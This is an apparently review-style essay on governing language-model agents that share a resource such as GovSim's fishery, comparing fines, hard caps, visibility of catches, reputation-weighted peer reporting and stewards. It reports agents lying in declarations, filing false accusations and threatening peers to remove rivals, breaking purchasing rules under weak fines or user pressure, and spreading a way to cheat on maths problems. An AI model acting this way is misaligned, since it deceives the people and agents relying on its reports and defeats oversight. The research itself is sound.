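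The return also has to happen before the program tests for collapse. Under GovSim's collapse rule, returning 50 tons after regrowth would be too late to help anyone.

If the outsider isn't comparing payoffs, the column on deterrence is irrelevant and only the state of the lake matters. The group then needs containment, which limits the damage an agent can do, whatever it tries to do. So before relying on a fine, a designer would benefit from knowing whether language models compare payoffs as the formulas assume.

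### Whether language models respond to payoffs

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of a kind that companies might deploy in large numbers. Six agents start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds they put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a probability stated in the prompt. The catastrophe is like a fine on the whole group. If its probability is above one half, the group does better on average by meeting the target, for example with 20 units each, than by contributing nothing and accepting the risk. Below one half, contributing nothing is better.

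Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed roughly 20 units each at every positive level of risk. Their averages differed by at most 0.2 units between the low and high levels. Grok 4.20 contributed far more than the target required. At zero risk, where contributing helps nobody, every model except GPT-5.6 Luna still contributed. Strong risk aversion could explain the flat contributions at positive risk, but not the contributions at zero. In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified the strategy with the higher payoff and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed the same, so the problem was not always a failure to recognize the better strategy.

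The standard prompt did not give the agents a goal. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the agent's own final cash payoff mattered, average contributions at zero risk fell to 0.3 units for Claude, 1.4 for Gemini and 4.8 for Qwen, while Grok stayed at 36.7. Only GPT also clearly adjusted to the size of the risk, contributing 7.7 units at a 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%. GovSim's prompt tells agents to optimise their income, so they may behave more like the agents given the payoff goal. Even with that goal, raising p might change the behaviour of only one model in five. Each condition had only ten games, and the agents had to add up the pool themselves, so some wasted contributions may be arithmetic errors.

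*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested fines more directly, though with single agents and no shared resource. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, and the cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. By the same logic as on the lake, a fine deters if it is at least $2,400/p. The small fine, $2,400 with an "unlikely" audit, is too low. The large one, $7,200 with a "likely" audit, is high enough if p is at least one third.

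The results for five of the models show how much the wording and the small fine mattered. "Command" means the prompt required certified suppliers, and "notice" means it only mentioned the regulation.

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Notice, no fine | Notice, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
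| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |

Under a command, the large fine brought Gemini back to 100%. So Gemini compares the fine with the savings when the prompt mentions a fine, and otherwise obeys the command. Okamoto and colleagues liken this to Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centres, where a fine for late pickups led parents to come late more often, apparently because they saw it as a price. In a commons, a fine below the break-even point may therefore be worse than a plain rule. But the experiment changed the fine and the odds of an audit together, so the drop may come from learning that enforcement is weak. Each percentage rests on at most 25 trials, with a margin of roughly 10 points either way.

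Other models hardly reacted to the fine. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied at least 90% of the time when given a command, whatever the penalty. But compliance fell to 9% or less in all twelve models when a user mentioned an urgent deadline and the prompt gave only a notice with the small fine. An agent's behaviour can evidently depend more on what someone tells it than on any fine.

Sanctions worked better in a market experiment reported in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce, and often divided the market between them. A written ban on collusion made no reliable difference. A system that detected signs of collusion and applied published penalties cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, with 90 runs in each condition. The system never altered the firms' decisions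 directly, so the agents themselves must have changed their choices. They also received public information about enforcement, which may account for part of the effect.

*Law in Silico* (2025) supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Crime rates in societies simulated with Qwen2.5-72B fell as the stated severity of punishment rose, which may only reflect the model's predictions of how people behave. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports less adaptation in older Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their contributions to a public good stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, whereas human contributions decline, and adding a punishment stage didn't increase them. Even the largest model almost always contributed when told the round was the last, though a selfish player would then have no reason to. Teo notes that more capable models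 in another benchmark do defect in the last round, so this may be a limit of small models.

A null result from multiplying the stakes is less worrying, because multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves every comparison the same, and even a perfect payoff maximiser would not change its choices. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by 3 and by 10 and found no qualitative change in the models' choices. The models became more willing to cooperate when the experiment raised only the benefit that cooperation gives the other player. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) also found broadly similar play at ordinary and high stakes, although switching the prompt from English to Vietnamese often reversed a model's behaviour.

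Some models respond to some penalties under some prompts, but this evidence doesn't justify assuming that an untested agent will. A designer can test this with little effort by running the actual agents with no fine, with a fine well below the break-even point and with one well above it. If catches hardly differ between the two fines, increasing the fine further probably won't help.

### Containing an agent that penalties do not change

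A larger fine won't deter an agent that ignores payoffs, counts only the present, can't pay, or forgets each penalty before its next decision. Containment protects the fish directly instead of trying to change the agent's decision. *Restitution Over Deterrence* describes a fishery where a greedy outsider emptied the lake within two or three rounds, and where immediately returning its catch protected the stock.

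Expelling an offender can only limit later harm, so it saves nothing if the offender has already emptied the lake. If the offender took 20 tons, the other four can expel it, catch 7.5 tons each while the lake recovers from 80 tons, and then catch 12.5 tons each from a full lake.

Containing an agent by returning its catch requires much better detection than deterring it does. A large fine can make up for a low detection probability p, and an agent that responds to the fine never takes the extra fish. An outsider that tries to empty the lake every month will succeed the first time the group fails to detect it. For the lake to have fish at the start of the twelfth month, the group must detect the outsider eleven times in a row. The probability of this is p¹¹, which is 31% when p is 0.9, 57% when it is 0.95 and 90% when it is 0.99.

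A hard cap built into the software, as Reid and colleagues recommend, avoids this problem. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point to an established distinction between regimentation, which limits what agents can do, and enforcement, which relies on monitoring and sanctions. Where a designer can't impose a cap, someone has to see each excessive catch before the fish breed.

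## Deciding what the agents can see

Information can change how agents behave even when no sanction follows. A designer can decide separately whether to show the agents the stock, each agent's catch, the rule or cap in force, and what the others intend to do.

| Information | How it may restrain agents | How it may backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | Agents can work out the current limit and take less when the lake shrinks | A large stock may look like permission to take more |
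| Each agent's catch | Agents that hold back only if others do can check; heavy users may expect questions | Agents may copy the largest catch |
| Rule or cap | Agents that can't calculate the limit no longer have to | Agents may treat a maximum as a target |
| Intentions | Agents can settle on a plan before anyone fishes | Agents may lie, or scare one another into grabbing first |

Information about the stock and information about catches overlap a little. On the GovSim lake, agents can usually work out the total catch from the stock. If the lake held 100 tons last month and holds 90 now, then 45 tons remained before the stock doubled, so the group took 55. An agent that took 10 can work out that the other four took 45 between them. This fails only when the lake is back at 100 tons, because any total catch of 50 tons or less leads there. Agents that see the stock but not the catches can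 therefore tell that somebody overfished, but not who.

### Showing what each agent took or gave

The largest reported effect of visibility comes from a public goods game. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave four GPT-4o-mini players $20 each for a single round with a multiplier of 1.6. Players either went to separate rooms and told a moderator their contributions privately, or announced them in the common room. Average contributions rose 25 percentage points, from about 35% of the endowment in private to 60% in public. In a review of 71 studies with human players, the effect was 6%.

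Neither figure is a good forecast for a fishery. The players went in a fixed order, so in the visible version the last one could hear three contributions before choosing its own. Some of the rise may come from later players copying earlier ones, which agents on the lake can't do within a month because they all choose at once. Each version ran only five times, and the published p-value of 0.016 matches a test that counts all 40 players as independent, although players in the visible games heard one another's contributions.

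*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), another replication of GovSim, includes a conversation in which reporting each agent's catch by name helped directly. Four agents running DeepSeek-V3 each took 10 tons, and a fifth, Luke, running GPT-4o-mini, took 20. After the mayor read out the catches, one of the others asked Luke why. Luke replied that 20 had seemed to balance its own catch well against the lake's future, and suggested that the group set a limit. If that was the real reason, Luke had made a mistake, and a question was a simpler remedy than a fine. But this is one conversation, and agents that could see only the stock might also have proposed a limit.

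Agents in the original GovSim runs rarely used the chat to blame anyone. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo classify what the agents said. It classified 54% of utterances as negotiation, 45% as information and 1% under a heading that covered both excuses and punishment. A human annotator agreed with its more detailed labels 72% of the time. Agents that had caught more than the others usually avoided the subject instead of arguing for a bigger share.

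### The missing test of monitoring alone

No published experiment appears to add only monitoring to a commons game played by language models. GovSim's comparison without communication also removes the announcement of catches. In the fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, every agent can see all past catches in every condition. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, each agent has both a tendency to monitor and a tendency to punish, so monitoring is combined with sanctions.

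The closest thing to such a test is the sustainability game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026). Twenty agents running GPT-5-mini play for up to 40 turns. Each owns polluting industry, clean industry and military force, and can attack the handful of agents it is linked to and seize their industry. Polluting industry uses up a common stock, the biosphere, and so does any military force that exceeds an agent's clean industry. Everybody loses if the stock runs out. Unlike the lake, this stock can only shrink, though the prompt leads agents to believe that clean industry can replenish it.

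Bhandary and colleagues ran the game 96 times, and in half of the runs each agent could see what its neighbours owned. With that information, the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 3.5% to 22.6%. But agents could also see whom to rob, and attacks nearly tripled. The average share of agents that survived stayed at 55%. This is weak evidence about a lake where agents can't attack each other, because agents in the game saw holdings rather than catches, and each combination of settings ran only once.

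A proper test would be easy to build, because *Theory of Scene* already uses a version of GovSim that removes conversation but still shows each agent the current stock and everyone's earlier catches. An experimenter could run this version with the catches shown and with them hidden, then repeat both conditions with conversation restored. Agents who can talk but can't see each other's catches could still report their own, truthfully or not, so that condition would show how far unverified reports can replace monitoring.

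### Showing the cap

Stating an explicit limit helped older models in the GovSim replications, but a visible number can also have a less welcome effect, according to *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026). The paper reports on POLIS, a research programme on institutions for AI agents. In its Resource Commons experiment, four agents share 100 units of computing capacity for one round. Each agent sees the needs and values of all four tasks and makes one request. The software cuts any request above 30 to 30, and if the total is still over 100, it scales all the requests down in proportion. One version of the prompt states the cap and another withholds it, but the software applies it in both.

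Each cell in the table shows how many of 256 decisions were requests for exactly 30 units, all by agents whose tasks needed less. The decisions come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2.

| Agents' objective | Cap hidden | Cap shown | Cap shown, plus an instruction to request only what the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Total welfare | 2 | 16 | 0 |

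Showing agents the cap raised these requests by 2.73 percentage points among self-interested agents and by 5.47 points among agents that were supposed to maximise everyone's welfare. Both effects are small but probably not due to chance (the 95% intervals are 0.93 to 4.54 and 2.99 to 7.95). Even one inflated request matters when capacity is tight. If four agents need 30, 30, 20 and 20 units, and one that needs 20 asks for 30, the requests total 110. That agent then receives 27 units, the other agent that needs 20 gets 18, and the two that need 30 get 27 each.

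The count doesn't show whether the visible cap led agents to ask for more, because an agent that would have asked for 40 without knowing the cap may have come down to 30. In GPT-4.1 Mini, at least, it seems to have raised requests. When that model pursued total welfare, its average overclaim ratio rose from 0.02 with the cap hidden to 0.07 with it shown, and efficiency fell from 0.96 to 0.90. Abdullah X picked out this model's results after the main analysis, so they need a fresh test.

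I would not take this as a reason to hide limits in a fishery, but a published cap should be safe even if every agent takes all of it. The GovSim number helps because it is the amount each agent should take, while the POLIS number is a ceiling that is too high for many of the tasks and adds up to 120 units if everybody uses it. A published limit of 12 tons each on the lake would have the same fault, because five agents taking the maximum would reduce a full lake to 80 tons.

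### Showing the stock

Bhandary and colleagues also tested what happens when agents know the true state of the resource. They added a line to the prompt giving the amount of biosphere left, updated every turn, and ran the game five times per condition. When the biosphere started at 10,000 units, uninformed agents had 73% of it left at the end and informed agents had 57%. When it started at 2,000, the agents exhausted it in every run, with or without the line, though informed agents attacked less (223 times per run, compared with 284).

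Bhandary and colleagues conclude that agents consume less cautiously once they know the stock is safe. The paper's abstract instead says that this information reduces depletion, but the reported results don't support that claim. With a 10,000-unit biosphere, the lost caution was probably not needed for survival. The agents' starting holdings use up 100 units a turn, or 4,000 over the whole game, so a group that never changed its holdings would keep 60% of the stock, and the informed agents ended close to that level. With 2,000 units, the same holdings would exhaust the biosphere in 20 turns, and knowing the stock did not help any group avoid this.

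The line also affected how the agents lied. In each turn, agents declared whom they would attack next, if anyone, and the prompt in this test allowed them to lie. Between 65% and 70% of declarations were false whether or not agents knew the stock. When they knew it, fewer agents named one target and attacked another, and more announced attacks they didn't carry out. In both cases, agents rarely promised peace and then attacked.

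False reassurance is a bigger danger on the lake than in this game. At 90 tons the stock looks nearly full, but a catch of 10 tons per agent is already too much. So it makes sense to announce the stock together with the catch limit it implies.

### Sharing intentions

Suppose each of the five agents will take 10 tons if it expects the others to do the same, but 15 if it expects them to overfish. Everyone taking 10 is stable, and so is everyone taking 15. If the agents expect overfishing and announce only their decisions, they all announce 15, which confirms their expectations. If each also announces that it would take 10 if the others did, they learn that all five would accept 10.

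Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Ripple Effect Protocol*, built a messaging system on this idea. Along with its decision, each agent sends a "sensitivity", a statement of how the decision would change if circumstances did. The protocol combines the messages an agent receives and uses them to update a coordination variable, which guides that agent's next decision:

θᵢ(t+1) = θᵢ(t) + Agg{ sⱼ(t) : j ∈ Nᵢ }

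Here θᵢ is agent i's value of the variable, sⱼ is the sensitivity from agent j, Nᵢ is the set of agents that i receives messages from, and Agg is the rule for combining messages, which may be a language model. In the fishing test, the variable is a sustainable quota.

That test used Fishbanks, a teaching game in which companies decide where to send their boats. Twelve agents running Claude 3 Haiku played eight seasons, with results averaged over five trials. In the comparison group, agents shared their decisions and reasons in ordinary prose. The protocol improved a sustainability index by 25.2% and a measure of the fish population's health by 28.9%. The index stayed above its critical threshold two seasons longer, but the fish eventually ran out.

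The protocol also supplied a quota, which the comparison group lacked. Explicit numbers help a lot in GovSim, so some of the improvement may come from the quota rather than from knowing the others' intentions. A third group with a quota but no sensitivities would separate the two effects. Chopra and colleagues also assume that agents don't misreport, which is a strong assumption because a false promise of restraint can persuade others to leave more fish.

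In the sustainability game, the shared stock was better preserved when agents made declarations, even though many of these were false. When agents could see their neighbours' holdings, adding declarations cut the share of runs that ended in extinction from 40% to 7% and raised the biosphere left at the end from 26% to 42%. However, the average share of surviving agents fell from 65% to 35%, and 44% of declarations were false even when the prompt did not permit lying. Giving agents a record of each neighbour's past truthfulness reduced extinctions from 13% of runs to none, but hardly changed how often they lied. On the lake, keeping such a record would require monitoring, so that announced catches could be compared with actual ones.

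### Public, anonymous and private disclosure

Agents can respond quite differently to the same catches, depending on who sees them and in what form. In the earlier example of Luke's month, there were four catches of 10 tons and one of 20.

| Disclosure | What the agents learn | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public, with names | Luke took 20 | Question, persuade, fine or exclude Luke |
| Public, without names | Somebody took 20 | Agree on a limit, but not single anyone out |
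| Total only | The group took 60 | Reduce their own catches |
| Private, to one monitor | The monitor alone knows about Luke | Rely on the monitor to act |

The group would also take 60 tons if everybody took 12, so agents that see only the total can't tell a shared miscalculation from one greedy member. Willis and colleagues similarly keep their players anonymous. But anonymity protects agents from retaliation, and it keeps their owners' business private where usage would reveal it. Private disclosure to a monitor has the same advantages but requires trust. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), for instance, only the leader sees the report of true catches.

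Whether agents talk in public also matters. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) compares communication channels in a game where agents decide how much to contribute. Cooperation averaged 59% without communication, 70% with private messages only, and 92% when agents could speak publicly, whether or not they could also message privately. Gemini cooperated less with private messages alone (31.5%) than with no communication (55.5%), which the paper attributes to side deals and promises that nobody can enforce. Even with every channel open, Qwen reached only 62% and often lied while defecting. These results favour a shared chat over private ones for agents sharing a lake, though they come from a different kind of game.

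### What accurate monitoring costs

GovSim needs no separate monitoring because the program that removes the fish also records who took them. A designer can get nearly the same record by having all agents reach a resource through one metered interface. Elsewhere, accurate monitoring costs money, and small errors matter. An extra ton per agent is enough to empty the lake in GovSim, so a meter that is off by a ton can fail to detect the overfishing.

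Measuring the stock before and after fishing is a cheaper first check because it takes one calculation a month instead of five inspections. The designer can then reserve inspections of individual catches for months when the total exceeds the limit. This protects the stock but misses unequal shares, such as one agent taking 30 tons while the others take 5 each. Random inspections also save money, but they are safe only if fines deter the agents.

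Costs rise again when a breach is a matter of judgement, such as whether an agent fished responsibly. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* uses language models as judges. To establish which agents had really broken the rules, it used GPT-5-mini to read each agent's last three rounds. GPT-5-mini's verdicts matched those of a more expensive check using GPT-5.4 for 81% to 89% of agents, and it tended to miss breaches rather than invent them. The enforcement system itself uses Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, because large models would be too expensive at scale. In the basic version, the small model runs once for each accusation by another agent, so the cost grows with the number of accusations.

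Somebody also has to pay for inspections. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which an agent can pay for information that helps another agent. Everyone can see the warning it then gives, but not whether it paid for the information. Similarly, a fishing agent that volunteers as monitor could save the cost of an inspection by reporting that all is well without checking. Paying the monitor from a common fund covers its costs but doesn't prove that it did the inspections, so the designer should also re-inspect a random sample of the catches it has cleared.

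## Using reports from the agents without rewarding false ones

A meter can record how much an agent takes, but it can't detect whether the agent lied to the group or talked a neighbour into overfishing. Other agents may notice this, and under peer reporting they accuse anyone they believe has broken a rule. The institution then decides what to do about each accusation. Reports can also save money where inspections are expensive, because the institution can use them to choose where to inspect.

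Agents can have an incentive to report others falsely, because those that remain after an exclusion may gain from it even when the accusation was false.

### Three environments with good and bad agents

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt tested what agents do with such a system. Each run had equal numbers of "good" and "bad" agents and lasted up to 15 rounds. They ran each setting with eight random seeds.

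| Environment | Agents | What an agent earns | What it sees of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media marketing | 16 to 64 | Votes for its advert from 64 simulated users | The most popular adverts |
| Chatbot competition | 16 to 64 | A point whenever simulated users prefer its answer to a rival's | The rival's answer and a leaderboard |
| Fishery | 4 to 20 | The fish it catches | Everyone's last catches |

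The fishery is harder to exhaust than GovSim's lake. It starts full with 3,000 fish, and no agent can take more than 100 a round. Regrowth follows the logistic rule with r = 0.3, so the largest sustainable catch is 225 fish a round, or about 11 each for 20 agents. The rules, which Ye and Steinhardt adapted from a United Nations code for responsible fishing, tell agents to fish sustainably, err on the side of conservation and be honest about their catches, but they don't specify a sustainable catch.

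There were two kinds of bad agent. One was a Qwen3-Next-80B model fine-tuned (trained further) on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, all unrelated to fishing or reporting. Its good counterpart had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. The other kind had no extra training but was told in its prompt to win at all costs. Two harsher versions of this prompt also encouraged the agent to misuse reports, one with hints and one openly.

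### When every report removes its target

Ye and Steinhardt began with a naive mechanism that removes any agent as soon as another reports it. A removed agent earns nothing for the rest of the run.

With fine-tuned bad agents, this failed in both market environments. The bad agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the good ones did, and the mechanism removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, however, the same kind of agent reported mostly accurately, and the mechanism removed bad agents faster.

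Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to self-interest. A marketing agent benefits when any rival is removed, honest or not, because they compete for the same votes, whereas a fishing agent benefits most when a heavy user is removed. With 20 agents, removing one that takes 100 fish a round frees about nine times as many fish as removing one that takes 11.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since removing an honest fisher still frees some fish. Catches are also easier to judge than adverts, and the fishing agents are prompted to maximise their reward "while the fishery survives". Chance is less likely to explain the results, at least the difference from the chatbot competition, because a random accusation would have been about equally accurate in either setting. In a sample of transcripts, the study's judge found violations by 56% of the chatbot agents and 55% of the fishing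 agents.

Agents prompted to win aggressively showed nearly the opposite pattern. In the two markets, they filed only modestly more false reports than good agents, and approached the fine-tuned agents' level only when the prompt hinted at misuse. In the fishery, they filed far more false reports than the fine-tuned agents, and most agents were removed within three rounds. Those removals may benefit the fish, so an experimenter who measured only the fish stock could mistake the outcome for success.

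Some of the fine-tuned agents wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting a rival to get rid of the competition. A few also used private messages to threaten others or recruit them as accusers. The chatbot prompt may have suggested the connection between reporting and competition, because it asked every agent, in a single sentence, to think about its leaderboard position and whether to report its rival. But the fine-tuned agents also misused reports under the marketing prompt, which had no such sentence.

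Another model fine-tuned on the same data, GPT-OSS-120B, also filed mostly false reports in the markets and mostly accurate ones in the fishery. Increasing the fine-tuning data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples led bad agents in the marketing environment to file more false reports. Changing the number of agents made no clear difference.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared the naive mechanism with four others that keep voluntary reports and permanent removal, and change only how a report leads to removal.

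| Mechanism | What a report does | What a false report costs the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the target | Nothing |
| Checked | Starts a check, which removes the target if it confirms the report | Nothing |
| Backfire | Starts the same check | Removal |
| RepVote | Adds the reporter's reliability score to the target's suspicion score; a check follows at 2/3 | A lower reliability score |
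| EscRepVote | Works as in RepVote | A loss of reliability that grows with every false report |

A small language model checks each report using the rules, the target's last three rounds and the reporter's reason. It outputs 0, 0.5 or 1, and only a 1 confirms the report.

Under RepVote, the reliability score of an agent is

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

where v is the number of its reports that the checker has confirmed and f the number that it has rejected. The constants are α = 2 and β = 1, so a new agent starts at 2/3, as if it already had two confirmed reports and one rejected. That is just enough to start a check by itself. After a check, the target's suspicion score returns to zero and the scores of all the agents that contributed to it change.

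EscRepVote makes each false report more expensive than the last:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

With k = 3, the first rejected report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third 9.

### Two true reports, then two false ones

Suppose an agent files two true reports and then two false ones, and the checker judges all four correctly.

| Reports so far | RepVote | EscRepVote |
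|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 1 true | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 2 true | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 2 true, 1 false | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| 2 true, 2 false | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/14 = 0.29 |

Under RepVote, the two true reports fully offset the first false one, and the agent can still start a check alone. After the second false report, it needs two more confirmed reports to regain that power, compared with 16 under EscRepVote.

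This is how EscRepVote limits what Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering, where an agent files true reports to earn credit for false ones. An agent that files 300 reports and wants to end at 2/3 or above can include 100 false ones under RepVote but only 9 under EscRepVote. It could include 42 if RepVote counted each false report three times, without escalation.

An agent with a low score of 0.29 can still start a check by reporting the same target in three different rounds, or in a single round if two other agents with the same score also report that target. The target then depends on the checker to judge the case correctly.

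The escalating penalty also harms honest agents, because the formula counts a true report that the checker wrongly rejects as a lie. If the checker rejects every tenth report from an honest agent, the agent falls below 2/3 at its 30th report and never recovers for long. If the checker rejects every fourth report, the agent falls below 2/3 at its fourth. A 15-round run may be too short for the slower version of this problem to appear. A designer of a long-lived system could let old rejections expire, but liars could then wait for their rejections to expire and lie again.

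### How well each mechanism picked out violators

Ye and Steinhardt track what share of violators and what share of compliant agents are removed over the rounds. They count as a violator any agent that the study's judge caught breaking a rule at least once, whichever group it came from. At the same rate of correct removals, the best mechanism wrongly removed agents at half the rate of the naive mechanism.

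To compare all the settings, they plot correct removals against wrongful ones and divide the area under the curve by the area that random removal would give. A score of 1 is no better than chance. A score of 2 means roughly that the mechanism removes violators at twice the rate of compliant agents. The score doesn't show how many violators remain, because removing 2% of violators and 1% of compliant agents gives the same score as removing 80% and 40%.

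| Mechanism | Marketing, fine-tuned | Marketing, aggressive prompt | Chatbot, fine-tuned | Chatbot, aggressive prompt | Fishery, fine-tuned | Fishery, aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.97 | 1.10 | 2.18 | 3.14 | 0.81 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 3.38 | 1.89 | 5.07 | 3.76 | 1.24 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 1.73 | 0.72 | 3.87 | 4.23 | 1.62 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 3.26 | 1.41 | 3.35 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
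| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 3.25 | 2.39 | 3.93 | 4.47 | 1.91 |

No mechanism is best in every setting. Checking reports is worthwhile in all six of these settings, even with a very small model. EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings that include the harsher prompts, and its lowest score was 1.77.

Backfire scored highest in five of the six settings where the prompt encouraged misuse of reports, because agents that file many false reports soon get themselves removed. But it is riskier, because it also removes good agents that make an honest mistake or whose checker makes one. With fine-tuned chatbots, it removed compliant agents faster than violators. In the marketing environment with aggressive agents, by the end it had removed about the same share of violators as EscRepVote but roughly twice the share of compliant agents. Backfire suits a designer who expects many deliberate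 false reports, while EscRepVote is safer when the kind of bad agent is unknown.

Small differences between these scores mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt tested other values of k with four seeds per setting, they also reran EscRepVote with its usual k of 3, and it scored 3.13 instead of 3.93 for chatbots with an aggressive prompt. Luck may also account for much of RepVote's large lead in the fishery, where it scored 7.65, because EscRepVote with k = 5 reached 8.93 there.

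The saving in computation is also less certain in a fishery. EscRepVote used less computation for checks than Checked in 8 of the 12 settings, but it used 6% to 40% more in three of the four fishery settings.

None of these scores shows whether the lake lasted longer. Agents see one another's catches only in the following round, so a report against overfishing arrives after the fish have been caught. The cap of 100 fish keeps this delay from emptying the lake, because one agent can take at most a thirtieth of a full lake in a round. GovSim has no such cap, so a report there could come too late to prevent a collapse.

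### Relying on a language model as judge

The study used GPT-5-mini to judge which agents had really broken the rules. Its judgments mostly matched those of a stronger judge based on GPT-5.4, but its errors varied a good deal between environments.

| Environment | Overall agreement | Stronger judge's violators that GPT-5-mini missed | Stronger judge's compliant agents that GPT-5-mini flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
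| Marketing | 88.8% | 83 of 341 | 17 of 555 |
| Chatbot | 80.8% | 110 of 548 | 60 of 339 |
| Fishery | 81.5% | 81 of 335 | 8 of 145 |

In the fishery, GPT-5-mini classified 218 agents as compliant, but the stronger judge classified 81 of them as violators. So more than a third of the 218 may have broken a rule, and some removals counted as wrongful were probably deserved. This problem affects every mechanism, so it casts more doubt on the exact rates than on the comparison between mechanisms.

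The agreement figures don't cover Qwen3-0.6B, the small checker whose verdicts remove agents. It sees only the agents' actions, as a real platform probably would, while GPT-5-mini also reads their private reasoning. Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to manipulate the checker directly.

A stronger model may still misjudge honest reporters. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tested whether language models could tell if a source reporting the payouts in a simple game was honest or lying. The models were also given a verified result from one round, which was enough to settle the question. The larger models reliably spotted a liar, but a 72-billion-parameter model called an honest reporter a liar 38% of the time when the payouts had stayed the same and 58% when they had changed. For a 70-billion-parameter model from another family, the rates were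 26% and 48%. Judging fishing reports is a different task, but error rates close to these would quickly ruin honest agents' scores under EscRepVote. Designers should test any checker on true reports as well as false ones before using it.

The designer can avoid the problem when a rule sets a numerical limit. If agents may take at most 10 tons and a meter records every catch, a program can check an accusation by comparing the recorded catch with the limit. A language model is then needed only for rules that a meter can't test, such as the rule against lying.

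Agents can also judge accusations themselves. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents share public gossip and decide whom to cooperate with. The experiment added two colluding attackers that never cooperated, praised each other and spread false criticism of honest agents. With most models, the honest agents still did better than the attackers, because capable agents compared the public reports and discounted the invented ones. This defence is weaker on a shared lake, where refusing to cooperate with a neighbour doesn't stop it from fishing.

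### Getting agents to report

A system that handles reports well still needs agents to file them. In early trials of the chatbot environment, good agents often missed obvious violations, so Ye and Steinhardt added the sentence about reporting to the prompt. Willingness to report also varies greatly between models. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked in teams with a peer that cheated. Claude Opus mentioned the cheating in at least 90% of its final reports, Claude Sonnet in 87%, and the other models in 0% to 20%. Telling agents to expect an auditor made no clear difference (31% against 29% overall).

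Some agents cannot report cheating because they are unaware of it. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a group of Google DeepMind research agents in which a way of cheating on mathematics problems spread through a shared library. About 24% of the agents refused to cheat and took steps such as alerting others or filing bug reports, but 62% did not know about the cheating. The group falsely "solved" the remaining 34 problems within 27 minutes.

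Ye and Steinhardt suggest requiring each agent to review a randomly chosen peer every few rounds, or paying a small bonus for reports that a check confirms. Random assignment keeps agents from choosing to review only their rivals. But a bonus for confirmed reports gives agents no reason to say that a peer did nothing wrong, and it may encourage them to accuse anyone the checker is likely to condemn.

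Halpern, Kash and Logan show in a theoretical model how to pay for monitoring with scrip, an internal currency that agents spend to use the system's services. They fund the payments from fees for those services instead of fines, because an agent that can leave and return under another name may never pay a fine. An agent could escape a low reliability score the same way. Under EscRepVote, an agent that has fallen to 0.29 could rejoin as a newcomer at 0.67, and its reports alone would immediately trigger checks again. A designer who can't tie each agent to a lasting identity could start newcomers well below 2/3, but their honest reports would then need support from other agents before anyone checked them.

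## Appointing or electing a steward

Peer reporting relies on every agent to watch the others. A group can instead make one agent its steward. How much good or harm a steward can do depends on its powers.

| Power | How it helps | How a steward can abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the true catches | The steward can tell the group who overfished | It can hide its own catch or blame somebody else |
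| Proposing a policy | The agents get a common plan, usually with a number in it | The plan can favour the steward |
| Opening the discussion | The steward can question an agent that took too much | It can steer attention away from its own conduct |
| Setting binding quotas | Nobody can exceed the limit | A wrong or self-serving limit binds everybody |
| Punishing | Overfishing costs the offender something | The steward can punish its critics and spare its friends |

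The first three powers let the steward inform and persuade, while the last two let it control what other agents take or earn. A steward can also have broader powers, such as enacting laws alone, or narrower ones, as when the group leaves punishment to its ordinary members.

### One month in AgentElect

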